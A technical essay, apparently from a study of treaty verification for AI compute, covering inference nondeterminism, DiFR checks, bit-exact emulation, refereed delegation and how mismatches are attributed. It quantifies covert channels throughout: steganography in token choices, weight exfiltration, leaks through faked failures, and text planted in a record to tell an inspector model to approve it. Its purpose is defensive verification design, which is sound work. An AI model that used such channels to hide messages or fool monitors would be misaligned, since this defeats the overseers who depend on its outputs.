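Comparing outputs works only if honest machines give the same answer, and AI machines often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that commercial language models can answer the same question differently even when the software always picks the highest-scoring token. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, reports that the company got 80 different answers when it ran one prompt 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B in this mode.

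The Verifier could accept small differences between its results and the Prover's, but a dishonest Prover could hide information in them. The Verifier could instead try to reproduce the Prover's arithmetic exactly, which critics say would be impractical for a working data centre.

### Why one sum can have two answers

AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, this format can represent only even numbers. Suppose a chip adds 256, 1 and 1 in this format. If it works from left to right, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a longer format, where rounding errors arise in the same way but are much smaller.

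A language model adds up thousands of products at every step, so rounding errors slightly change the score it gives each possible next token. This usually matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number of requests processed together, the number of chips and the chip version can all change a model's responses. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

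*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that little of the disagreement between honest machines is truly random. In most cases, the machines add the same numbers in different but repeatable orders. The exception is "atomic" addition, in which parts of a chip add their results to a shared total as soon as they are ready, so the order can change from run to run.

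If the software avoids atomic additions, the Verifier can work out the order from five pieces of information:

| What the Prover must record | Why it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Chip model | The circuits add products in fixed groups and approximate functions such as exponentials |
| Exact weights | A compressed copy of a model contains different numbers |
| How the model is divided among chips | Each chip may add up part of a sum before they combine the parts |
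| Software versions and custom code | The software decides the order of the larger sums |
| Batch size (the number of requests processed together) at each step | The software may switch to another method when the batch size changes |

Normally only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The Prover also has to record the settings for choosing tokens, such as the random seed.

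In Cankaya's experiments, the text of the other requests in a batch never affected the answer. The Prover might therefore be able to rerun one customer's request without bringing other customers' data into the evaluation environment. This may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Karvonen and colleagues note that the other requests can influence which parts a token uses.

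### Accepting small differences

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far a recorded answer departs from what the Verifier's copy of the model would have written. It relies on the way many systems choose tokens. The model gives each token i a score ℓᵢ, and the software adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, a setting that controls how varied the answers are:

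zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The token with the highest total zᵢ wins. A Verifier that knows the seed can generate the same random numbers, so only rounding should separate its totals from the Prover's. For each position in the text, it subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total:

δ = z(Verifier's choice) − z(recorded token).

If both sides chose the same token, δ is zero. If the Verifier's choice has a total of 14.2 and the recorded token has 14.1, δ is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the recorded token has 9.0, δ is 5.2, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The Verifier averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs. The Verifier can check a finished text in a single pass, which usually processes tokens three to five times as fast as writing the text.

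Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations. Some configurations were honest but differed in the type of chip, the number of chips or the software. Others were wrong in one respect, such as weights compressed from 16 bits to 4, a slightly higher temperature or a different seed.

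Honest machines chose the same token more than 98% of the time. The tests limited false alarms to 1% of honest batches of tokens. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to reliably detect 4-bit compression or a wrong seed. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. An unapproved model would usually differ from the approved one more than a compressed copy does, so one answer of a few hundred tokens should often be enough to detect it.

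A second method, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. The Prover's software records a short numerical summary of the model's internal values, and the Verifier compares it with its own. The Prover can't produce the right summary without running the correct model on the text, but it could generate the text some other way and calculate the summary afterwards. Activation-DiFR therefore can't replace the check on how the Prover chose each token.

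Detection was weaker when the honest machines varied more. With Qwen3-30B-A3B running on a mixture of A100 and H200 chips, the standard average couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0, although a statistic that gave more weight to rare, large differences could. One honest software package differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit memory setting did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. They think users should decide which differences count as noise. Rival states would have to negotiate how much difference to allow, and a Prover planning to cheat would want to allow more.

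A poor choice of reference can cause false alarms. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* later applied DiFR to three small models whose weights an attacker had altered to look harmless at full precision but turn malicious after compression. The test initially flagged honest compressed models too, because it compared them with an uncompressed reference. With a compressed reference, it caught every altered model the researchers tried and raised no false alarms.

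Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Many operators use it to save time, and each version would need a slightly different check.

### How much an answer can hide

A Prover could use the allowed differences to hide a message in its choice of tokens, a technique called steganography.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025) wanted to stop an intruder from smuggling out a company's model weights hidden in the company's answers to customers. Under a treaty, the smuggler would be the Prover, and the hidden data could be the results of undeclared work.

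They assume that the intruder controls the server and everything it sends, and that an accomplice outside can choose the prompts. Their defence also depends on an honest checking server, a log that nobody can alter, and a random selection of answers to check, which the intruder can't predict. They don't address other routes out of the building, which the tap and the physical defences would have to cover.

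The estimate of how much a sender can hide in an answer is based on the number of tokens that the check would accept at each position. If there are k such tokens, the sender can hide at most log₂ k bits there, which is two bits when k is four. The check rates some honest tokens as unlikely because its model of rounding is imperfect. If the language model ranks such a token among its top eight, the estimate allows for three hidden bits. If the token ranks lower, the estimate classes it as dangerous and allows for as many bits as a free choice from the whole vocabulary could carry, or about 17.

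Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the capacity for hidden information to less than 0.5% of the maximum. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days at a traffic volume that would otherwise allow it in about a day. The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, giving it as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction, a difference that matters to an honest Prover generating billions of tokens a day.

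The capacity could be even lower under stricter conditions. In the tests, only about 2% of positions left a real choice, usually between two tokens. If the sender can hide one bit at each of those positions and none elsewhere, the capacity is about 0.02 bits per token. But the proof of this figure assumes that the receiver doesn't know the seed and that the server has little time to search for useful wordings. A Prover sending a message to itself would know the seed, so the looser limit is safer to use in a treaty.

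### From a tenth of a bit to 40 megabits a second

Cankaya and colleagues use the 0.5% figure to estimate how much a whole data centre could hide:

0.005 × 17 bits ≈ 0.1 bits per token

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits a second.

At 40 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model would leak out through the answers in about 2.3 days. Limiting physical leakage to 5 kilobits a second from each of the fleet's 350 eight-rack enclosures allows 1.75 megabits a second in total. The answers could carry more than 20 times as much, so enclosures, filters and jammers would do little good if the Verifier left this channel open.

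The estimate is a worst case because it assumes that every chip runs at full capacity, that the Prover controls every answer, and that it uses every acceptable choice of token to leak as much as possible. Full capacity is unrealistic because demand varies and chips fail, but the Prover could control every answer in a treaty, where it owns the servers and can read its own traffic after it passes the gateway. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leakage to be much lower, since a sender that kept choosing unlikely tokens would stand out.

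The estimate could be too low because the 0.5% comes from ordinary conversations. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that produce many more near-ties, and a state could send such prompts to its own servers continuously.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding noise as one remedy. For each token, the AI server would send about 50 candidates with their scores to a warden, which would add just enough noise to mask the rounding differences, choose the token and send it back. They estimate that this would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. Because the warden would then influence the model's answers, both sides would have to check its random choices, as they do for packet headers. The other remedy is to remove the tolerance.

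### Reproducing every rounding

In the bit-exact paper, Cankaya first tested whether ordinary AI software gives repeatable results. He ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented Nvidia chips, using two common programs, vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers, without special settings for repeatability. When he kept the five recorded conditions fixed, the results of repeated runs matched bit for bit. Results also matched between copies of the same chip in different companies' data centres.

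The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. He traced the problem to atomic additions in the code that unpacks the weights. One version of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one piece of unpacking code and identical results with another. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the only mixture-of-experts model he tested that didn't give repeatable results, failed for the same reason.

Repeatability would be enough if the Verifier could rerun the work on the same kind of chip. But a rival may not trust that chip, so Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that imitates Nvidia's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It adds numbers in the same groups and order as the chip and cuts off the same digits. For functions such as exponentials, where the chip uses its own approximations, the emulator looks up the chip's output, which he recorded for every possible input.

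Emulation also requires knowing which kernel (a small program for one operation) Nvidia's software library selects for each matrix size. Cankaya found no simple pattern in these selections, so he catalogued them by querying the library.

He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. Each layer has two main parts: an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. These were the results:

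| What the emulator reproduced | Chips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward block | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | No differences from a reference library |
| One attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | No differences in 71 million values |
| Whole model, 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | No differences |
| One multiplication step with the standard library, 100 tokens | H100 | 37.9% of values differed |

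The H100 failure occurred because Nvidia's library switched to a kernel whose inner workings aren't public. Cankaya saw this only with short texts and thinks researchers could work out the order of addition by experiment. The larger gap is between a 4-billion-parameter model and the models a treaty would cover. The emulator doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, but Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no operation that the emulator lacks. He also hasn't tested chips from other makers, though other researchers have measured how AMD's chips add numbers.

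### What emulation would cost

An ordinary processor is much slower than an AI chip, but the Verifier needs to check only a small sample. Cankaya assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and answers that average 6,000 tokens, including the prompt. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, so 3,200 answers require

2 × 100 billion × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

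Three large server processors could do this in a day at normal arithmetic speed. Cankaya would multiply that by at least ten to cover the extra work of imitating another chip, which gives about 30 processors. In his pessimistic case, with 32,000 texts of 100,000 tokens each, the same multiplication gives around 2,750 processors. This may still be too low, because the formula leaves out part of the attention computation, which becomes substantial in long texts.

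Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a violation if 0.1% of answers break the rules. But his sample consists of 50 batches of 64 answers. If the Prover grouped forbidden requests so that they filled 0.1% of the batches, 50 batches would have only a 5% chance of including one of those. The Verifier should instead choose 3,200 answers from different batches. This need not take more computation, since the emulator could calculate one answer without the others in its batch, as long as it knew the batch size.

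Emulation would also make it easier to use evaluation machines that differ from one another. Each party could run the emulator on processors that it designed and made, and all the machines should still agree exactly. A third state would no longer need to make a leading AI chip or borrow one from a rival. In cut-set terms, emulation would remove the untrusted AI chip from the evaluation environment.

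The parties would still need an accurate description of the Prover's chip. If they all copied one description, it would become a shared component that an attacker could target. An innocent mistake in it would usually make an honest answer fail, but tampering might make a false answer pass. To avoid this, each party could itself measure a sample of the chips.

### What exact agreement still leaves open

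Exact recomputation rules out unexplained differences, but the Prover may still have legitimate choices. If it can choose the seed, for example, it can try several and send whichever answer carries the message it wants. The two sides could prevent this by choosing seeds with the coin-flip protocol that the gateway uses for packet headers.

The Prover also chooses the batch size. Where two tokens are nearly tied, processing seven requests together instead of eight might change which one is picked. The Prover could hide one bit in the output this way, record the batch size truthfully and still pass an exact check. Nobody seems to have measured how much information this could carry. It should be less than the check with tolerance allows, because changing the batch size affects every answer in the batch at once.

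The effect of batch size can also help the Verifier. If the Prover declares a batch of eight requests but secretly adds a ninth, the rounding in the declared answers may match a batch of nine and expose the hidden request. Cankaya therefore describes rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software. In his tests, however, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt. Rerunning the work on a different type of chip, without emulation, also hid the effect of batch size, because the differences between the chips were just as large.

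### Making the order of addition fixed

The Prover could also change its software so that the batch size no longer affects the results. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests the chip is processing. Thinking Machines built such kernels in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues say these kernels give identical results whenever the model, software and chip stay the same, and Cankaya puts the loss of speed at about 20%.

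DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took this further in its V4 models. According to Cankaya, its April 2026 technical report describes batch-invariant and repeatable kernels for the whole model and claims that they reduce speed very little. The claim is DeepSeek's own, but it concerns a large mixture-of-experts model in commercial use, where a 20% slowdown would be expensive.

Other researchers prefer to avoid special kernels. *LLM-42*, from Microsoft, objects that they have to be written separately for each operation and slow down all requests, including those that don't need repeatable answers. It observes that the next token usually stays the same when the batch changes, and proposes scheduling the work differently to take advantage of this. Verde, another system, fixes the order of operations to get identical results on several types of Nvidia chip.

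Batch-invariant kernels prevent the Prover from hiding information in its choice of batch size, but they also keep the Verifier from using rounding to detect an undeclared request. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results vary with whatever property the Verifier wants to check. The parties would have to decide which risk worries them more, and that may depend on whether the Verifier can account for the chips' time another way.

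### Whether operators would have to freeze their software

A commenter on Cankaya's system draft objected that exact recomputation works only if every part of the software is repeatable at the same time, including the mathematical libraries, communication between chips, automatic tuning by compilers, custom kernels and the system that supplies data. Some operations have no repeatable version, and much of the code belongs to vendors who don't publish it. Any update could change the results without warning, so operators would have to either stop updating or retest everything after each update.

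Cankaya replied that he meant identical results under fixed conditions, so a new version doesn't have to agree with the old one. He added that developers have their own reason to want repeatability, since it makes training more stable, and that the order of addition reveals almost nothing about their trade secrets. This reply led the critic to concede the point for running models.

The experiments support Cankaya's claim about speed, but they also confirm that software updates can change the results. When he moved from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to version 12.1, the model's internal values changed by 1–5%, while a later minor update changed nothing. Operators can keep updating, but someone has to preserve every version for as long as the Verifier can challenge old records. The emulator would also need a new catalogue whenever an update changed the choice of kernels. A large operator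 that writes its own kernels would have more of this regular maintenance than the rented machines in Cankaya's tests required.

### Why training is harder

The critic didn't withdraw the objection for training, and Cankaya's experiments don't cover training. To train a model, the chips work backwards through its layers to calculate how each weight should change, then add up their results. Atomic additions are more common in training. Cankaya found them in parts of FlashAttention-3, a widely used package for calculating attention, and in other code for the backward calculation. Repeatable alternatives exist, and he reports that DeepSeek already prefers them, but nobody has yet shown that a training step can be emulated exactly.

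Each training step also starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so step 50,000 depends on all the steps before it, unlike a customer's request, which can be checked without knowing what the model wrote for anyone else. Random checks could work, contrary to the critic's conclusion, if the Prover committed to the weights before and after each step, much as in the zero-knowledge design for training runs, and the Verifier reran a few randomly chosen steps. The Prover would have to store those weights or be able to recreate them.

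A single step also takes a lot of computation. If a training run takes 10²⁶ operations over 100,000 steps, each step takes 10²¹ operations, about as many as 800,000 of the answers in Cankaya's estimate. A cluster of 35 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about eight hours for one step, and ordinary processors would take far longer. To make checks practical, the Prover would have to commit to smaller pieces, such as one chip's contribution to a step. The Verifier would then need evidence of what the chips sent one another. The links between chips carry much more data than the links to customers, and Cankaya expects that taps could record only random samples of it.

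Accepting small differences is also riskier in training. A small deviation in an answer to a customer affects only that answer, but each training step builds on the previous one. A Prover that stayed within the limit at every step might therefore still push the model far from the declared result over 100,000 steps.

Cankaya would start with checks on running models and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. An audit can test what a model does, but it can't reliably show which data the developer used or how much computing the training took. Rules about either would still need a record of the training run.

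## What a mismatch proves, and what it leaks

Even if exact recomputation eliminated rounding differences, a mismatch would show only that two results differ, not which one is wrong or whether anyone had cheated. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A failed check might come from an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or screening software that misclassified an unusual case.

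The pattern of the mismatch gives some clues:

| Cause | What the check would show | Evidence that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An unapproved model wrote the answer | The approved model disagrees at many tokens | All the checking machines find the same differences |
| The Prover hid a message in its choice of tokens | Disagreement at a few tokens | Similar differences in answers from many chips |
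| The Prover recorded the wrong settings | Small differences, often in many answers | Other plausible settings reproduce the answer exactly |
| One of the Prover's chips miscalculated | Often a single wrong token | Other mismatches involve the same chip |
| The screening program made a mistake | The answer matches, but the program flags it | A different program or a person disagrees |
| A checking machine failed or was sabotaged | The checking machines disagree with one another | A rerun, or a referee that finds the wrong step |

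A single wrong token doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong, because the checker can give the approved model the recorded text, including that token, and see whether the model would have continued the same way. A faulty chip might therefore explain one wrong token, but it can't plausibly explain a fluent answer that a different model wrote.

A hardware error is also unlikely to explain a record that doesn't match its hash. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study at the physics laboratory CERN that found 500 errors in about 97 petabytes of written data, or one per 194 terabytes. If each of 3,000 daily challenges covers 60 kilobytes, the Prover retrieves only 180 megabytes a day. At CERN's error rate, disc errors would spoil a challenge about once in 3,000 years. Cankaya's rule that a missing or altered record fails outright therefore seems fair to an honest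 Prover that keeps backups.

### How often AI chips miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an alarm. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for it in training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance. They found 18 incidents in about 35 million chip-hours and traced them to 13 faulty chips. Only three incidents had caused a visible failure in training.

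Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). Meta used 16,384 chips, so this is one interruption per 3.5 million chip-hours. ByteDance had one incident per 1.9 million. At these rates, Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 chips would have between one and three incidents a day. Both rates come from training and count only incidents that someone noticed.

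The number of incidents doesn't show how many answers would be wrong, because a faulty chip could spoil one answer or thousands. Meta has found silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000. If every such machine corrupted every answer it produced, about 0.1% of answers would be wrong. The real share should be much lower because most errors are intermittent. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty chip, and only one run went wrong.

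Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 faulty chips from ByteDance's clusters. When they replayed the work that first raised an alarm, some chips erred every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Errors often appeared only with particular operations and ranges of numbers.

The checking machines should cause far fewer accidental mismatches than the Prover's servers. A cluster of 35 chips would have an incident about once every six years at ByteDance's rate.

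### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose the Verifier makes 3,000 checks a day, 0.01% of the records break the rules, and the checks catch every violation they sample. The Verifier then finds 0.3 violations a day on average. If 0.1% of honest records also produce a mismatch, there are about three false alarms a day. About 3 of every 3.3 alarms are therefore false, and the chance that any particular alarm is real is

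0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%.

The 0.1% is an assumption. It is the highest rate consistent with the Meta figure for hardware faults alone, but wrong settings and software errors could raise it.

Rerunning the check on an independent machine helps if the checking machine caused the false alarm by chance. The second machine would repeat the error only one time in 1,000, so false alarms would fall to 0.003 a day and about 99% of the remaining alarms would be real. But if the error is in the record, for example because a chip miscalculated three weeks ago, every rerun on a healthy machine will produce the same mismatch.

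| Share of false mismatches that persist in a rerun | False alarms left per day | Chance that a remaining alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 17% |
| All | 3 | 9% |

The three-machine evaluation environment already performs these independent reruns. If all three machines find the same mismatch, a chance error in one of them can't explain it. The remaining false alarms are mostly the persistent kind, so a fourth or fifth run would add little. Investigators need to examine the Prover's server and its records instead.

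### Tracing an error to its source

ByteDance's engineers find this problem difficult even without an opponent. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a faulty chip miscounted some data and the program later crashed at a correct line of code. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware. A software bug can also look like a hardware fault, and one of the alarms in Lei and colleagues' system came from a bug in the training software.

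Zheng and colleagues replay the exact work, with the same model and data, on the suspect chips and on healthy ones. They first compare hashes at a few points to find the group of chips where the results diverge, then compare every layer within that group until they reach the faulty chip. Confirming the fault then took less than an hour in their cases. The method depends on the software giving repeatable results, because otherwise normal variation would hide the fault.

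Standard hardware tests are much less reliable. They missed more than 60% of the faulty chips in Zheng and colleagues' experience, and the manufacturer's tests caught only two of eight in Lei and colleagues' trial. One chip passed every test after a restart, then failed again a month later.

These results weaken the evidence that inspectors could get from testing a chip. If a Prover blames a chip and it then fails a replay, the excuse is plausible. But the excuse could still be true if the chip passes, because some faulty chips fail so rarely that a replay can't be expected to reproduce the error.

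### When the screening program is wrong

Screening mistakes could be far more common than hardware faults. If a program wrongly flags 1% of legitimate records as fraudulent, 3,000 checks a day produce 30 false alarms, compared with 0.3 real ones. Running the same program on another machine would usually produce the same error.

The 1% is illustrative, because Cankaya gives no measured error rate for this kind of screening. He lists the programs' precision and resistance to deception as open questions. For example, a record might contain text instructing an inspector model to approve it, which would cause missed violations rather than false alarms. He also points to Clio, which Anthropic uses to analyse how customers use its models. Clio helps find coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately doesn't let its results trigger automatic enforcement.

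A second program, written separately, could remove some of the false alarms. People could then read the cases on which the programs disagree, but each case they read exposes a customer's data. The parties could reduce this exposure by tuning the program to flag fewer records, though it would then miss more violations.

### A weak referee for two strong machines

If the checking machines disagree, a weaker machine can find the wrong one without relying on another powerful machine. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a weak client that gives the same computation to several servers and is guaranteed to identify the correct answer if at least one of them is honest.

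In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a referee finds the first step where the servers' calculations diverge and checks only that step. An instructor could do the same with two executors. The paper describes a prototype for ordinary Windows programs that worked on commercial cloud servers.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapt the method to AI. A single training step is too much work for a weak referee, and the state of a model can take up many gigabytes, so their search has two phases:

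1. Each machine sends hashes of perhaps 20 checkpoints from the training run. The referee finds the first pair that differ. The machines rerun only the stretch before that checkpoint, saving 20 more, and repeat this until they reach a single training step.
2. Each machine lists the operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.

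With N checkpoints in each round, the machines repeat 1/N + 1/N² + … = 1/(N − 1) of the run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, using 20 checkpoints means repeating about 5% of the run and storing a few hundred gigabytes, while using 100 reduces the repeated share to about 1% but takes several terabytes.

The referee can often settle a disagreement without calculating anything. If the machines disagree about which operation comes next, it can check the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about an input, it can trace the input to the last checkpoint or to an earlier operation. It repeats the operation only if the inputs are the same and the outputs differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

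### What reproducible operations cost

The referee can find a dishonest machine this way only if honest machines always agree exactly. Verde fixes the order of addition with a library called RepOps. Compared with standard software, it increased running times by these amounts:

| Model | Chip | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
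| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning) |

Using two machines at least doubles the total work, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes less than ten times the work of a single ordinary run. They estimate that the cryptographic proofs available at the time took 10,000 times the work or more.

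RepOps would need much more work before it could check a leading model. It uses 32-bit arithmetic, while most large models use shorter formats, and it guarantees matching results only when each machine uses a single chip. Its tests used only Nvidia chips. A treaty using RepOps would have to require the Prover to run RepOps on its own servers, because otherwise the answers would not match. Emulating the Prover's chips would avoid that requirement, but emulation also has limits.

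### Who could referee between states

The assumption of one honest machine suits two rivals because each trusts its own machine and so can expect to win a dispute that the other side's machine causes. This would make the Prover's veto in the evaluation environment less attractive. If the Prover's machine returned a false result to block a damaging verdict, the referee could trace the error to that machine.

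If all the machines are dishonest but give different answers, the protocol rejects every answer except one, which is also wrong. If they all give the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to settle.

Arun and colleagues suggest that the client or a public program on a blockchain could be the referee. Neither suits a treaty, because the Prover wouldn't accept the Verifier as referee and a public program would expose part of the model. But the parties could break the disputed operation into smaller ones until only a single addition or multiplication remained. A very simple device could check that, so a neutral state without an advanced chip factory could supply the referee. Each side could also supply its own, since an honest disagreement about such simple arithmetic is unlikely.

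The referee would have to stay inside the evaluation environment, because a sabotaged machine can leak information by choosing where to make its error. The location of one error among a billion steps can carry about 30 bits, so the Verifier should learn only which machine was wrong.

Even a correct ruling doesn't show why the machine was wrong. A machine with a faulty chip would lose the dispute just as a sabotaged one would. If the fault was intermittent, the machine might give the right answer when it reran the disputed part of the computation, and the dispute would end without a finding. A saboteur could imitate this by blocking a verdict and then correcting the "error" as soon as the referee began its search.

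The referee has still less to offer when the parties disagree about what a record means, such as whether it amounts to fraud.

### What a deliberate fault reveals

Withholding a verdict when the machines disagree doesn't prevent every leak, because the absence of a verdict is also information. Devices such as smart cards have a similar problem. An attacker can cause a temporary fault in a card so that it produces a wrong answer that reveals its secret key. The usual defence was to have the card check each answer and withhold the wrong ones. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, showed that an attacker can still learn bits of the key from whether a correct answer appears.

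As a simplified example, suppose a card uses a certain stored number only if the next bit of its key is 1. The attacker corrupts that number. If the card still gives the right answer, the bit is 0, and if it gives no answer, the bit is 1.

In the evaluation environment, the Verifier's own machine could cause a mismatch by returning a wrong verdict whenever a customer's prompt contained a certain name. The comparison would fail, no verdict would leave the environment, and the Verifier would learn from the missing verdict that the name was in the prompt.

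Cankaya sets a fault budget, a limit on tolerated faults, and counts each fault as one bit. But if the Verifier can see which checks failed, each fault can carry more than one bit. There are about 4.5 billion ways to choose three out of 3,000 checks, so three faults a day can carry 32 bits. The environment could reduce this to two bits by releasing all the day's verdicts together and reporting only the number of faults, from zero to three. However, the Verifier would then not know which records remained unchecked, which would help a Prover that had deliberately blocked their verdicts.

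The budget also has to allow for accidental faults. Suppose healthy machines produce an average of three mismatches a day, at random. They would exceed a limit of three on about a third of days. They would exceed a limit of ten only about once in nine years, but a saboteur could use ten faults a day to send up to 94 bits. If the machines were reliable enough to produce only a few mismatches a year, the budget could be much smaller, so reliability helps protect the Prover's secrets as well as reducing false accusations. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage through faults would be acceptable.

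### Faked failures in the data centre

The Prover can use the same method to get information out of its servers. It can cut off an answer to a customer at a point that encodes a message for an accomplice, then blame a hardware failure.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information such failures could carry. They found no failure rate for chips that serve customers, so they used Llama 3's training run as a rough guide. It had one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 a day in a fleet of 200,000 chips. If an answer can stop after any of 8,000 tokens, the stopping point carries up to log₂(8,000) ≈ 13 bits per failure. The total is about one kilobit a day, enough for roughly 70 tokens of text.

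The choice of which answers to interrupt could carry more information. If the accomplice can see all 17 billion of the fleet's daily requests, choosing 96 of them adds nearly three kilobits. The total would still be far less than the 40 megabits a second that could leak through the model's choice of words. This leak would matter mainly if the hidden work produced a short result, such as a password or a decision.

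Cankaya and colleagues suggest checking the committed traffic for an unusual number of failures. If that isn't enough, the warden could interrupt some answers itself, so that an accomplice couldn't tell which failures the Prover caused. This would reduce the leak, but some customers would have their answers cut off for no other reason.

### Hiding among false alarms

The main objection to relying on mismatches is that a cheater can blame each one on a malfunction. Cankaya raises this objection to his own design. If the Prover expects the Verifier to accept such excuses, fear of exposure will deter it less. But if the Verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

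Suppose the checks have a 95% chance of catching a violation, but investigators can prove cheating in only one case out of ten. The chance of exposure is then 9.5%, so the loss from exposure must be more than ten times the gain from cheating to deter it.

The Verifier might still detect cheating from the total number of alarms. In the example with three false alarms a day, there would be about 1,095 in a year, normally varying by about 33 in either direction. Violations would add about 110, more than chance would usually explain. Over a single month, they would add only nine alarms to about 90, which is within the normal range.

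For this to work, the Verifier has to know the honest rate accurately, but the Prover can influence that rate. For example, the Prover could use worn chips during the trial period to make a high rate look normal. The rate may also change without any deception. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 40% of the faults appeared about a year after installation.

A Prover could also keep a chip it knows is faulty and blame it for suspicious answers. To make this harder, the parties could require the Prover to commit in advance to which chip handled each request, and to retire any chip it blames. Retiring faulty chips should also reduce honest errors. Lei and colleagues found 13 incidents in the first half of their study and five in the second half, after ByteDance removed the faulty chips they identified.

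None of this helps much when the Prover uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Recomputation will reproduce the answer exactly, so the Prover has no mismatch to blame on a chip. It can claim instead that the screening program misclassified the use.

Cankaya wants tests before deployment to establish what typically causes false alarms. He also wants the two sides to agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage and always ends in a finding of either error or malice. He hasn't specified the stages, and he asks what lessons nuclear, chemical and biological weapons inspections could offer for the procedure.

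One possible order would start with the steps that reveal least:

1. The machines rerun the check inside the evaluation environment, and a referee resolves any disagreement between them.
2. The environment tries other plausible settings, in case the Prover recorded the wrong ones.
3. The Prover brings in the chip it had named in advance, and investigators replay the exact work on it.
4. Vetted people from both sides read the record.

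If every persistent mismatch reached the last stage, three false alarms a day would expose more than 1,000 customers' records a year, even if the Prover never cheated. Some cases would also remain unresolved, because the parties could not tell with confidence whether a chip that fails once in 100 million replays had caused the mismatch. They would have to decide how many unresolved cases to tolerate. An honest Prover with ageing chips could exceed a low limit and be condemned, but if the limit were high, a dishonest Prover would know how many violations it could explain away.
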